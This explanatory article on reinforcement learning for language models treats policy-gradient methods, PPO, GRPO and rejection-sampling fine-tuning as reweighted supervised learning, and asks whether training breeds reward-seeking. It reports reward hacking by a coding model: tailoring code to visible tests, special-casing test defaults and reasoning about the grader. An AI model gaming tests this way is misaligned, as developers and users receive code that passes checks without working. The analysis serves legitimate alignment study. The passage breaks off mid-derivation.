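# Reinforcement learning as reweighted supervised learning on a model's own outputs, and what this implies about reward-seeking

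## Language models, rewards and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a system by scoring its outputs. A separate program scores each output, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies the output the system should have produced, and the algorithm makes that output more likely. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, many RL updates amount to supervised learning on text that the model itself wrote, with each piece of text weighted by its score.

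People have drawn conclusions about the character of trained models from this fact about the algorithms. Some argue that if RL only makes some of a model's own outputs more likely, it strengthens habits and need not create a desire for high scores. Others argue that a tendency to chase scores is one of the things this kind of training can strengthen. Safety researchers care which view is right because a model that chases its score will do whatever it expects to score well, even when its developers wanted something else.

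### Probabilities, losses and gradient steps

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives the example of a toy model with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

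The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs y. RL researchers call this distribution the model's *policy* and write it π(y|x). Because products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to work with, researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The *log-probability* of "all the" is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and raising it makes the output more likely.

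Language models are trained to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, a measure of error that for a single token is minus the log-probability the model gave to the correct token. The toy model's loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". A *gradient step* changes each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If the toy model's only parameters were the four raw scores from which it computes its probabilities, one step of size 1 towards "all" would raise that word's probability from 0.44 to about 0.64 and lower the other three.

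Real training steps are far smaller. They also change weights that the model uses for every text, so a step that makes one output more likely shifts the probabilities of many others. Much of the later argument is about these side effects.

Developers first apply this procedure to enormous quantities of web text. They then do *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which uses the same loss on a smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training language models, describes the usual practice of leaving the prompt out of the loss, so that the model learns to respond rather than to imitate the person asking. In the period after ChatGPT appeared, about ten thousand examples written by people could produce a state-of-the-art result, but today a strong model writes most of the responses. In both cases, ordinary SFT trains the model on responses from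 another source, regardless of what the model itself would have written.

### Learning from scores

Suppose developers want a coding model to get better at fixing bugs. The training program gives the model a bug report and a copy of the software, and the model reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits a patch. One complete attempt, including any written reasoning and every use of a tool, is a *rollout*. A *grader* scores each rollout, and the score is the *reward*. Here the grader is a script that runs tests on the patched software, and the reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

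The program collects several rollouts for each of many bugs. It then takes a gradient step that makes high-reward rollouts more likely and, in most versions, low-reward ones less likely. The formula behind this step is called the *policy gradient*. The program then discards the old rollouts, samples new ones from the updated model, and repeats the process. The model therefore generates its own training data, and the data change as the model is updated.

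Researchers call this kind of training *on-policy*. In the strict sense, according to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the samples come from exactly the current version of the model. People who train models on human preferences often use the term more loosely to include samples from an earlier checkpoint, such as the model at the end of SFT. This difference matters because some of the equivalences between RL and supervised learning hold only on strictly on-policy data.

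Developers often want the model to gain reward without drifting too far from where it started, and for that they need a way to measure drift. The standard one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it depends on their order. Suppose the coding model starts out writing a cheap workaround in 10% of rollouts and a proper fix in the rest, and after training the split is half and half. Counting only these two kinds of output, the divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.51, and that of the original from the trained model is 0.37. A common recipe subtracts a multiple of the first quantity from the expected reward, with a frozen copy of the original model serving as the *reference model*.

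### Where rewards come from

Some tasks have an easy test of success. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the grader can be a program that compares the model's final answer with the right one. For code, developers use test suites, which they now build in bulk. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the pipeline behind Alibaba's Qwen models. The pipeline takes a past fix from a public project and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. It then restores the software to its broken state and writes a script that runs the tests. It accepts the script only if it fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one.

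Other tasks have no such check, so developers often train a *reward model*, a second language model that outputs a single score. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled with the one a human or AI judge preferred, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this set-up. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls RLHF an important tool for deploying recent systems. The Qwen Team also uses other graders: language models that mark a web page against a checklist (about 26 items per task on average), programs that click through the page in a live browser, and the replies of working programmers to a coding assistant.

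None of these measures exactly what the developers want. One task in the Qwen Team's collection had a test that required a typo in the output message, so a model that spelled the message correctly would fail. Undeserved high scores are more worrying. When the checklist grader was given only source code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without improving the page.

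### Three ways to pass the tests

The coding model can earn its reward in more than one way. It might find the fault and write correct code. It might special-case the tests by writing code that detects the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Or it might work out what the grader checks and write whatever will pass.

The second and third of these occur in training. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of rollouts by their model Qwen-Turbo on its training tasks. The review flagged 30% of rollouts for tailoring code to the visible tests and just under 9% for deciding on a patch by reasoning about the grader. In one flagged rollout, which involved a date-handling library, the model detected that the tests set certain conversion factors to their default values and wrote a branch that checks for exactly those defaults. In another, it went back and forth on whether to restore a test file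 and considered whether the grader had altered the tests or would run its own.

The flagged behavior could let a model pass illegitimately, but it isn't proof of cheating. A branch that follows the tests' set-up may sometimes be what the software needs. Rollouts tailored to the tests passed 52% of the time and those with reasoning about the grader 56%, compared with 60% for all rollouts. The behavior may work badly, or it may be more common on harder bugs, and a correlation can't distinguish these explanations.

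The argument depends on the grader giving every passing rollout the same reward. For example, five of eight attempts at a bug might pass. Three of the five contain a real repair, one contains code that recognises the test inputs, and in the last the model works out what the test script checks for and writes that. The reward depends only on test results, so all five get a reward of 1 and the update raises the probability of each. The last attempt could even end in the same patch as the three real repairs, if the model concludes that the surest way to satisfy the grader is to fix the bug. It would then differ from them only in its reasoning, which is part of the rollout, so the update makes that reasoning more likely too.

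### A number the model need not see

In everyday speech the model "gets" a reward, as a dog gets a biscuit. The standard procedure contains no such event. The model writes its rollout, the grader computes a number, and the training code uses the number to decide how to change the weights. At no point does the number have to enter the model as input. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an essay that helped to set off the debate, replaces the biscuit with a grimmer picture. Someone tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the others. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none of them ever tasted a biscuit. (The picture is loose, since training edits one set of weights and does not choose among a hundred animals, but the missing biscuit is the point.)

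Ringer took this to show that a model will not learn the goal of getting more reward, because the model does not receive the reward. The essay allows for other dangers. Training might still favour a model with an internal goal that correlates closely with reward, and such a model might deceive people to achieve that goal.

It is harder to say how much the observation proves. The coding model never receives the 1 or the 0, but it can read the test files, and its original training text includes plenty about how companies train and grade language models. It can therefore hold beliefs about its grader without ever seeing a score. Developers can also put the reward into the input. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes policies that take a desired amount of reward as part of their input. Training labels each past attempt with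 the reward it earned, and the user later asks for a high reward. So in the usual set-up the model doesn't see the reward itself, but it can still have information about what earns it.

### Two questions

Researchers have long connected reinforcement learning (RL) with weighted supervised learning, and Eysenbach and colleagues trace the connection through work going back to 1997. They describe RL as alternating between finding good data and imitating it. A crude version collects attempts from a slightly randomised copy of the current policy, keeps the 10% with the highest reward and trains on those as if a teacher had supplied them. In their formulation, the imitation step is exactly supervised learning as long as the data stay fixed, but the two steps together raise a lower bound on the logarithm of expected reward, not expected reward itself. Any claim that an RL method is the same as weighted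 supervised learning therefore has to specify in what sense. The two may make identical updates, make updates that only roughly agree, or follow different paths that would end at the same policy if both ran to completion.

Even if an update is the same as weighted supervised learning, that alone doesn't tell us whether the trained model seeks reward, because supervised learning can also produce right answers for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. It compares this with an RL agent that collected the coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level throughout training but had learned to run to the right. In both cases, the training data fitted two rules equally well, and the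 system learned the unintended one.

Seeking the grader's approval can be another unintended rule of this sort. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Watching the coding model pass its tests therefore won't reveal which goal it has. Suppose, though, that the model came to believe its grader now rewarded the shortest patch, whether or not it worked. A model that had written good code because it expected the grader to approve would start writing short patches, while a model with a habit of fixing bugs or recognising test inputs would keep doing so.

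## The policy gradient as weighted log-likelihood

The SFT loss is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, so software can differentiate it with respect to the model's weights. It can't do the same with a test script. The policy gradient avoids this problem by differentiating only the probabilities of the outputs and treating the rewards as constants.

### The derivation

Fix a prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of output y and r(y) for its reward. The expected reward is

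J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all outputs. The model's parameters affect J only through π, so the gradient of J with respect to them (written ∇J) is

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many outputs. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), which rearranges to ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting gives

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

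The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a training program can estimate it by drawing N rollouts and computing (1/N) Σ r(yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ). SFT on the same N texts would use (1/N) Σ ∇log π(yᵢ), which differs only in lacking the factor r(yᵢ). Stanford CS 224R's 2026 lecture slides, *Policy Gradients*, describe the policy gradient as "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward".

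Williams (1992) named this rule REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and proved that the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. The theorem describes the average direction of a step. It doesn't guarantee where training ends up, and Williams noted that such algorithms can settle on an inferior choice.

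A rollout with tool use mixes the model's tokens with text from the environment, such as file contents and error messages. Liu explains in *Policy Gradients*, a set of notes on the Stanford course, that the probabilities of the environment's responses don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. This leaves the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of the model's tokens, multiplied by the rollout's reward. In a passing rollout, each token in the line that fixed the bug therefore gets the same weight as each token in a pointless file search or in speculation about the grader.

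### Three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to the second and 0 to the others. The parameters are the three raw scores, or *logits*, from which the model computes these probabilities.

We can compute the gradient directly by differentiating the expected reward, which here is the probability of the second answer. Its derivative with respect to the second answer's logit is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16. Its derivatives with respect to the first and third logits are −0.2 × 0.7 = −0.14 and −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02. The gradient is therefore (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02).

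Weighted supervised learning on the model's own samples gives the same update. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with a 1 in that answer's place and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities. For the second answer this is (0, 1, 0) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1). The model produces that answer in 20% of samples. Those samples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the average update is 0.2 × (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) = (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02).

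### What is identical and what isn't

The two routes give the same gradient at the current parameters when the samples and their weights are treated as constants. In practice, the training code minimises a *surrogate loss*, the negative of the weighted average of log π(yᵢ), which software differentiates automatically. Liu warns against differentiating through the sampled outputs or their returns.

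The surrogate loss has the right gradient, but its value doesn't measure progress. In the three-answer example, its average value is −0.2 × log 0.2, or 0.32. If training raises the right answer's probability to 0.5, the average on fresh samples becomes −0.5 × log 0.5, or 0.35. The loss has risen even though the model is right two and a half times as often.

It also matters that the sampling probabilities are held constant when taking the gradient. If we differentiated the expected value of r log π in full, including the parameters' effect on how often each answer is sampled, the right answer's weight would be 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61, and training would make that answer less likely. RL therefore follows the gradient of a new weighted log-likelihood at each step, whereas SFT maximises a single fixed log-likelihood.

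### Baselines

The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradients of those probabilities sum to zero. Since π(y) ∇log π(y) is the same thing as ∇π(y), it follows that

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

SFT on equally weighted fresh samples from the model therefore has no effect on average. Subtracting the same number b, called the *baseline*, from every reward does not change the average update, because the extra term is b times zero. The baseline may vary from prompt to prompt, but it must not depend on the output being rewarded. The usual baseline is the average reward for the prompt, and the reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*.

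In the three-answer example that average is 0.2. The table lists the update to the three logits for each answer the model might sample.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Update without baseline | Update with baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (wrong) | 0.7 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.06, 0.04, 0.02) |
| Second (right) | 0.2 | (−0.70, 0.80, −0.10) | (−0.56, 0.64, −0.08) |
| Third (wrong) | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.14, 0.04, −0.18) |
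| Average | | (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) | (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) |

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline changes every single-sample update but leaves their average the same. It reduces the variance of a single update (its mean squared distance from the average) from 0.18 to 0.11. Liu gives the constant that minimises the variance as an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of each ∇log π(y). Here that constant is about 0.5 and reduces the variance to 0.07, but practitioners rarely use it.

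Noise can affect the result of training as well as its speed. Williams considered a unit with two possible outputs, both earning positive reward. Without a baseline, each update raises the probability of the output that was sampled, even if it was the worse one. Learning is then a random walk that tends towards the better output but can get stuck on the worse one. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update moves towards the better output.

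### Negative weights

A baseline gives below-average outputs negative weights, so the update lowers their log-probability. Ordinary SFT has no negative weights, so a trainer can supply a better text but can't mark a text as one to avoid. In RL, when the coding model reasons about its grader and then fails the tests, the update makes that reasoning less likely along with the rest of the rollout.

Pushing an output down is also less precise than pushing one up, because the probability it loses can go to other wrong outputs. In the table's third row, the model gave a wrong answer, and the update raises both other logits, but it raises the first answer's most. A step of size 1 would take the first answer, which is also wrong, from 0.70 to 0.73, and the right answer from 0.20 down to 0.19. This can't happen with only two outputs, as in Williams's case, because pushing down the bad one always raises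 the good one, but with three, only the average update over many samples reliably points in the right direction.

A more serious difficulty is that log-probability has a maximum of zero but no minimum. The SFT loss can't go below zero, but a term with a negative weight can always lower the loss further by making its output less likely. Each tenfold drop in the output's probability lowers the loss by another 2.3 times the size of the weight. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that, on a fixed set of samples with some negative rewards, the objective goes to infinity if the probability of even one bad output goes to zero. Fresh sampling avoids the problem because a very unlikely output is rarely sampled, so its probability is rarely pushed down again.

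The argument that baselines are harmless also depends on sampling from the current policy. If the data come from another distribution, E[∇log π(y)] is no longer zero. Le Roux and colleagues show that the baseline then acts as a KL term. A positive baseline pushes the policy away from the sampling distribution, and a negative one pulls it closer.

### PPO: ratios and clipping

Sampling rollouts takes a lot of compute, so many training programs take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. The standard correction multiplies each weight by the *importance ratio* ρ = π(y)/π_old(y), so outputs count for more if the current model is more likely to produce them than the old one was. The expected gradient then equals the on-policy gradient.

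The exact ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method from 2017, usually uses each token's own ratio when applied to language models. This approximation is reasonable only while the two policies are close. Liu calls such ratios "a local correction, not a license to use arbitrary stale data".

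PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For a token with advantage A, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where *clip* means that ρ is replaced by the nearer limit when it leaves the range. The weight on ∇log π is then ρA or zero. Take ε = 0.2 and a token to which the old policy gave probability 0.50. If its advantage is positive, it keeps the weight ρA until its probability passes 0.60, and after that it contributes nothing for the rest of the batch. If its advantage is negative, the weight vanishes once the probability falls below 0.40. A token that has drifted the wrong way keeps its weight, so the update can still correct it.

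On the first step, ρ is 1 for every token, no clipping occurs, and the weight is A. *S-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, links ρ to log-likelihood with the approximation ρ ≈ 1 + log π(y) − log π_old(y). To first order, maximising reward times the ratio is therefore the same as maximising reward times log-probability. The paper then sets the reward to 1, replaces the sample with a reference answer, and gets the SFT loss. The approximation is good for small changes (at ρ = 1.2, log ρ is 0.18 and ρ − 1 is 0.20) and gets worse as the policy moves away from π_old.

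### GRPO: grading within a group

PPO normally estimates advantages with a second network that predicts reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use the second network. The training program samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

Five of the coding model's eight attempts at the bug passed, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = 0.77, and each failure gets −1.29. The code that recognises the test inputs gets the same weight as a real repair. If only one attempt had passed, its weight would have been 2.65, whether it repaired the bug or recognised the test inputs.

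The group mean can be subtracted from each rollout's reward even though it includes that reward, which seems to break the rule about baselines. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with G rollouts, each weight is (G − 1)/G times what it would be if the mean covered only the other rollouts. For a group of eight, every weight shrinks by an eighth.

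Dividing by the standard deviation does change something. For rewards of 0 and 1, with k of G rollouts correct, Bay and Yearick prove that the update for a prompt is exactly

σ × (average ∇log π of the correct rollouts − average ∇log π of the incorrect ones), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

The factor σ is the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when one rollout in eight passes, and zero when all pass or all fail. Without GRPO's division by σ, the factor would be σ², so the division gives lopsided groups relatively more influence. Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward have no influence under either rule. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be like this on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems.

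For a single prompt, the division affects only the size of the step. Across many prompts it changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write a whole family of methods as supervised updates with a weight on each sample, and work out what each choice of weights maximises. If p is the probability of a correct answer to a prompt, REINFORCE climbs the average of p. GRPO, for large groups, climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). That slope is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. (Training on the correct samples alone comes close to climbing log p.)

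Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) objects that it concentrates the gradient on problems the model already solves reliably. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain p, and observe that a flexible enough model would maximize all of them by always answering correctly. The choice of objective changes how much weight each prompt gets, but all passing rollouts on the same prompt get the same weight.

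Two other parts of GRPO alter the weights. The original version divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a token in a failed rollout of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight it would get in a failed rollout of 100. The KL penalty adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to each token's weight, where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the token. In the *DeepSeekMath* run β was 0.04, so the penalty added −0.02 to the weight of a token whose probability had doubled since the start and +0.04 to that of a token whose probability had halved. The run took a single step per batch, so its importance ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. The weighted-likelihood description is therefore exact for this run, provided the weights include the length factor and the KL term.

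### Reweight, then project

Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, in *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020), break policy-gradient training into two operations. The first takes the current policy π and forms a better distribution by multiplying each output's probability by its reward and rescaling:

π′(y) = r(y) π(y) / J.

The second is projection, which finds the policy with the smallest KL(π′‖π_new) among those the network can represent. Projection is SFT on samples from π′. REINFORCE takes one gradient step of this projection and then forms a new target from the updated policy. This description requires non-negative rewards because probabilities can't be negative. On fresh samples, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average step.

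If the wrong answers in the three-answer example earn 0.5 instead, the expected reward is 0.6. Reweighting then changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08, which raises the expected reward to 0.67. Ghosh and colleagues prove that reweighting always multiplies the expected reward by 1 + Var(r)/J², where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the current policy. If the reward doesn't vary, the expected reward doesn't rise, for the same reason that a group whose answers all earn the same reward has no effect in GRPO. They also prove that an incomplete projection still raises the expected reward if it brings the policy closer to the target in the appropriate divergence.

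PPO fits this scheme less neatly. In Ghosh and colleagues' version, its target depends on exponentiated value estimates but not on the current policy's probabilities, and the projection reverses the arguments of the KL divergence. That order favours concentrating probability on the single best action, which they give as a reason PPO needs clipping.

A single policy-gradient step can lower the probability of the best answer, whereas full reweighting raises it. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0.9 and 0. Full reweighting raises the best answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.14. A policy-gradient step of size 1 on the logits lowers it to 0.097, because the more common second-best answer gains faster, while expected reward still rises from 0.73 to 0.76. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem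 in which the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. They prove that REINFORCE with exact gradients makes that response exponentially rare before recovering it, while expected reward rises throughout.

The target and the gradient step also differ when two outputs earn equal reward. Suppose 30% of the coding model's attempts at a bug are real repairs, 10% pass by recognising the test inputs, and the rest fail. Reweighting by reward gives a target of 75% real repairs and 25% test recognition, which keeps the odds between them at three to one. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits moves the odds to about 3.4 to one, in favour of whichever was more common to begin with. In a real network, shared weights can shift the odds further, and the reward formula doesn't limit how far.

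## Filtered behavior cloning and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest way to avoid negative weights is to discard the failures. *Filtered behavior cloning* is SFT on only those samples that pass a quality test, whoever produced them. If the samples come from the model being trained, or from an earlier version of it, the method is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT). With rewards of 0 and 1, the quality test is just whether the grader gave a 1. (Graded rewards call for weights in place of a filter.)

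In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use an online form of RFT to train small tool-using agents on search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. For each prompt, the current model produces eight rollouts. The training program keeps those a verifier accepts and raises the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote in them. It then sends the updated weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

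The technique goes by many names. Expert iteration is the general term for alternating between finding better outputs than the policy usually produces and training the policy to imitate them. STaR (2022) fine-tuned a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning ended in a correct answer. Soon after, RAFT and ReST-EM also trained models on selected samples of their own. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) lists the training of the Llama models and of DeepSeek-R1 among the technique's large-scale uses.

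### One pooled step

In REINFORCE without a baseline, a failed rollout has weight 0 and an accepted one has weight 1. The first SFT step on the pooled accepted rollouts from the current model is therefore the same as the REINFORCE step. SFT code, including Kim and colleagues', usually divides by the number of accepted samples or tokens in the whole batch, which changes the step's length but not its direction.

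The match holds only for the first step. After that, REINFORCE would draw new samples and PPO would apply importance ratios, whereas SFT keeps training on the old samples with weight 1.

### Averaging over each prompt's successes

Now suppose the program averages over the accepted rollouts of each prompt separately, so that every prompt with a success counts equally. Let p be the chance that the model answers the prompt correctly, which is the sum of π(y) over all correct outputs. An accepted rollout is a draw from the correct outputs, in which each appears with probability π(y)/p. The average gradient is therefore

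Σ [π(y)/p] ∇log π(y) = (1/p) Σ ∇π(y) = ∇p/p = ∇log p,

where both sums run over correct outputs. REINFORCE follows ∇p, so averaging over successes has changed the objective from p to log p. In the earlier three-answer example, where p is 0.2, the REINFORCE update was (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) and the average over accepted samples is (−0.70, 0.80, −0.10), five times as large.

Davis and Recht give this short proof, along with a procedure that achieves it exactly by sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has appeared and then averaging over those. They also point out that ordinary SFT is the special case where the grader accepts only one text, so log p is the log-probability of that text. In principle, one could do SFT by sampling until the model happened to write the target word for word, but this would take a long time.

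For a single prompt, the factor 1/p affects only the size of the step. Across prompts, it also changes their relative weight, because it multiplies the gradient by 2 when p = 0.5 and by 100 when p = 0.01. Going from 1% to 2% raises log p as much as going from 50% to 100%. The factor offsets the small size of ∇p on hard prompts. If a prompt has one correct answer with its own logit, the derivative of p with respect to that logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. REINFORCE's gradient is therefore about 25 times larger on the prompt the model solves half the time. The derivative of log p is 1 − p, which is about twice as large on the hard prompt as on the easier one.

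### Dividing by successes instead of samples

In practice, the number of samples is limited, and at a success rate of p = 0.01, a group of eight rollouts contains a success only 7.7% of the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) analyzes what happens with a fixed number of samples. Its method, MaxRL, starts from an estimate that differs from REINFORCE only in dividing the summed gradients of the accepted rollouts by the number of successes K instead of the number of samples N. If K is zero, MaxRL makes no update.

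The average update is easy to find. Whenever there is at least one success, the average over successes has expected value ∇log p. The chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update is therefore

[(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p] ∇p.

With N = 1 this is ∇p, the REINFORCE gradient, and as N grows it approaches ∇log p. Tajwar and colleagues obtain the same family from the series

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

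Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail, so 1 − (1 − p)^k is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one succeeds. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1 plus half that of pass@2, a third that of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary RL uses only the first term of this sum, while averaging over the successes among N samples gives exactly the first N terms. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

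The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies ∇p, with the GRPO row calculated for large groups.

| Rule | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over successes, 8 samples | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Average over successes, 128 samples | 72 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Exact log p | 100 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

These factors can affect which behavior a coding model learns. Suppose the model passes one bug's tests half the time, always with a real repair, and another bug's tests 1% of the time, always by recognizing the test inputs. REINFORCE puts 50 times more total weight on accepted rollouts for the first bug. Averaging over the successes among eight samples reduces the ratio to about 13, and optimizing log p exactly gives the two bugs equal weight. Giving hard prompts more weight therefore also reinforces whatever behavior passes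 them, which in this example is recognizing the test inputs.

According to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), REINFORCE and MaxRL both fit the model at each step to the same distribution of correct answers for a given prompt. REINFORCE weights each prompt by p, the model's probability of answering it correctly, while MaxRL with many samples weights all prompts equally.

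Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact log p training is the same as cross-entropy training. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy training, while REINFORCE barely improved from a low starting accuracy. On a million mazes, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat REINFORCE with a baseline and 128 rollouts per maze. They then trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, and in seven of eight comparisons its pass@k exceeded that of both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

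These experiments support giving hard prompts more weight, but they don't show that failed rollouts can be left out of training, because the version Tajwar and colleagues ran also subtracts a baseline. When one rollout in eight passes, it gets a weight of 7 and each failure gets −1. Song and colleagues' system uses only accepted rollouts, and its results were more mixed. When they trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a little general text, REINFORCE was more accurate on single attempts, while MaxRL solved more problems when allowed many attempts.

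Researchers disagree about whether log p is the right objective to maximise. Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood the principled objective and describe RL as a workaround for being unable to differentiate through a sampled answer. Davis and Recht reply, in effect, that the analogy with maximum likelihood is exact only when there is a single correct answer, and that they know of no rigorous reason to use the logarithm otherwise. They also stress that if the model never produces a correct answer, no rule in the table has anything to reweight.

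### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

RFT often takes many gradient steps on the same accepted samples. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how the later steps affect expected reward, using a bound that they trace to older work on RL.

Let π_ref be the policy that produced the samples, and assume it could have produced anything the trained policy π can. Write u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). The expected reward of π is then an average over the reference policy's samples:

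J = E_ref[u(y) r(y)].

For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Rewards are never negative here, so

J ≥ E_ref[r(y) (1 + log u(y))] = E_ref[r(y) log π(y)] + constant,

where the constant doesn't depend on π. With rewards of 0 and 1, the first term is the reference policy's success rate times the average log-probability of the accepted samples. That average is what SFT maximises, so SFT on accepted samples raises a lower bound on expected reward.

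At the start π equals π_ref, so u is 1 and the two sides agree in both value and gradient, which again shows that the first step is REINFORCE. The bound gets looser as the policy moves away from π_ref. If an accepted answer has become five times as likely, u is 5 but 1 + log u is only 2.6. The gap can grow far larger when an accepted answer becomes less likely. As its probability falls towards zero, the bound goes to minus infinity, even if the model has replaced that answer with another correct one and lost no reward.

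Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. The reference policy pulls each equally often, so its average reward is 0.75. The accepted pulls contain twice as many right pulls as left, so SFT converges to pulling right two-thirds of the time, which raises the average to 5/6. Always pulling right would earn 1, but the bound is minus infinity for that policy because it gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data. SFT trains only on the left lever's successes, because filtering removed the failures that would show it is the worse choice.

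Their repair introduces another distribution q and applies the inequality to π/q instead of π/π_ref. The result is

J ≥ E_ref[(q(y)/π_ref(y)) r(y) log π(y)] + constant,

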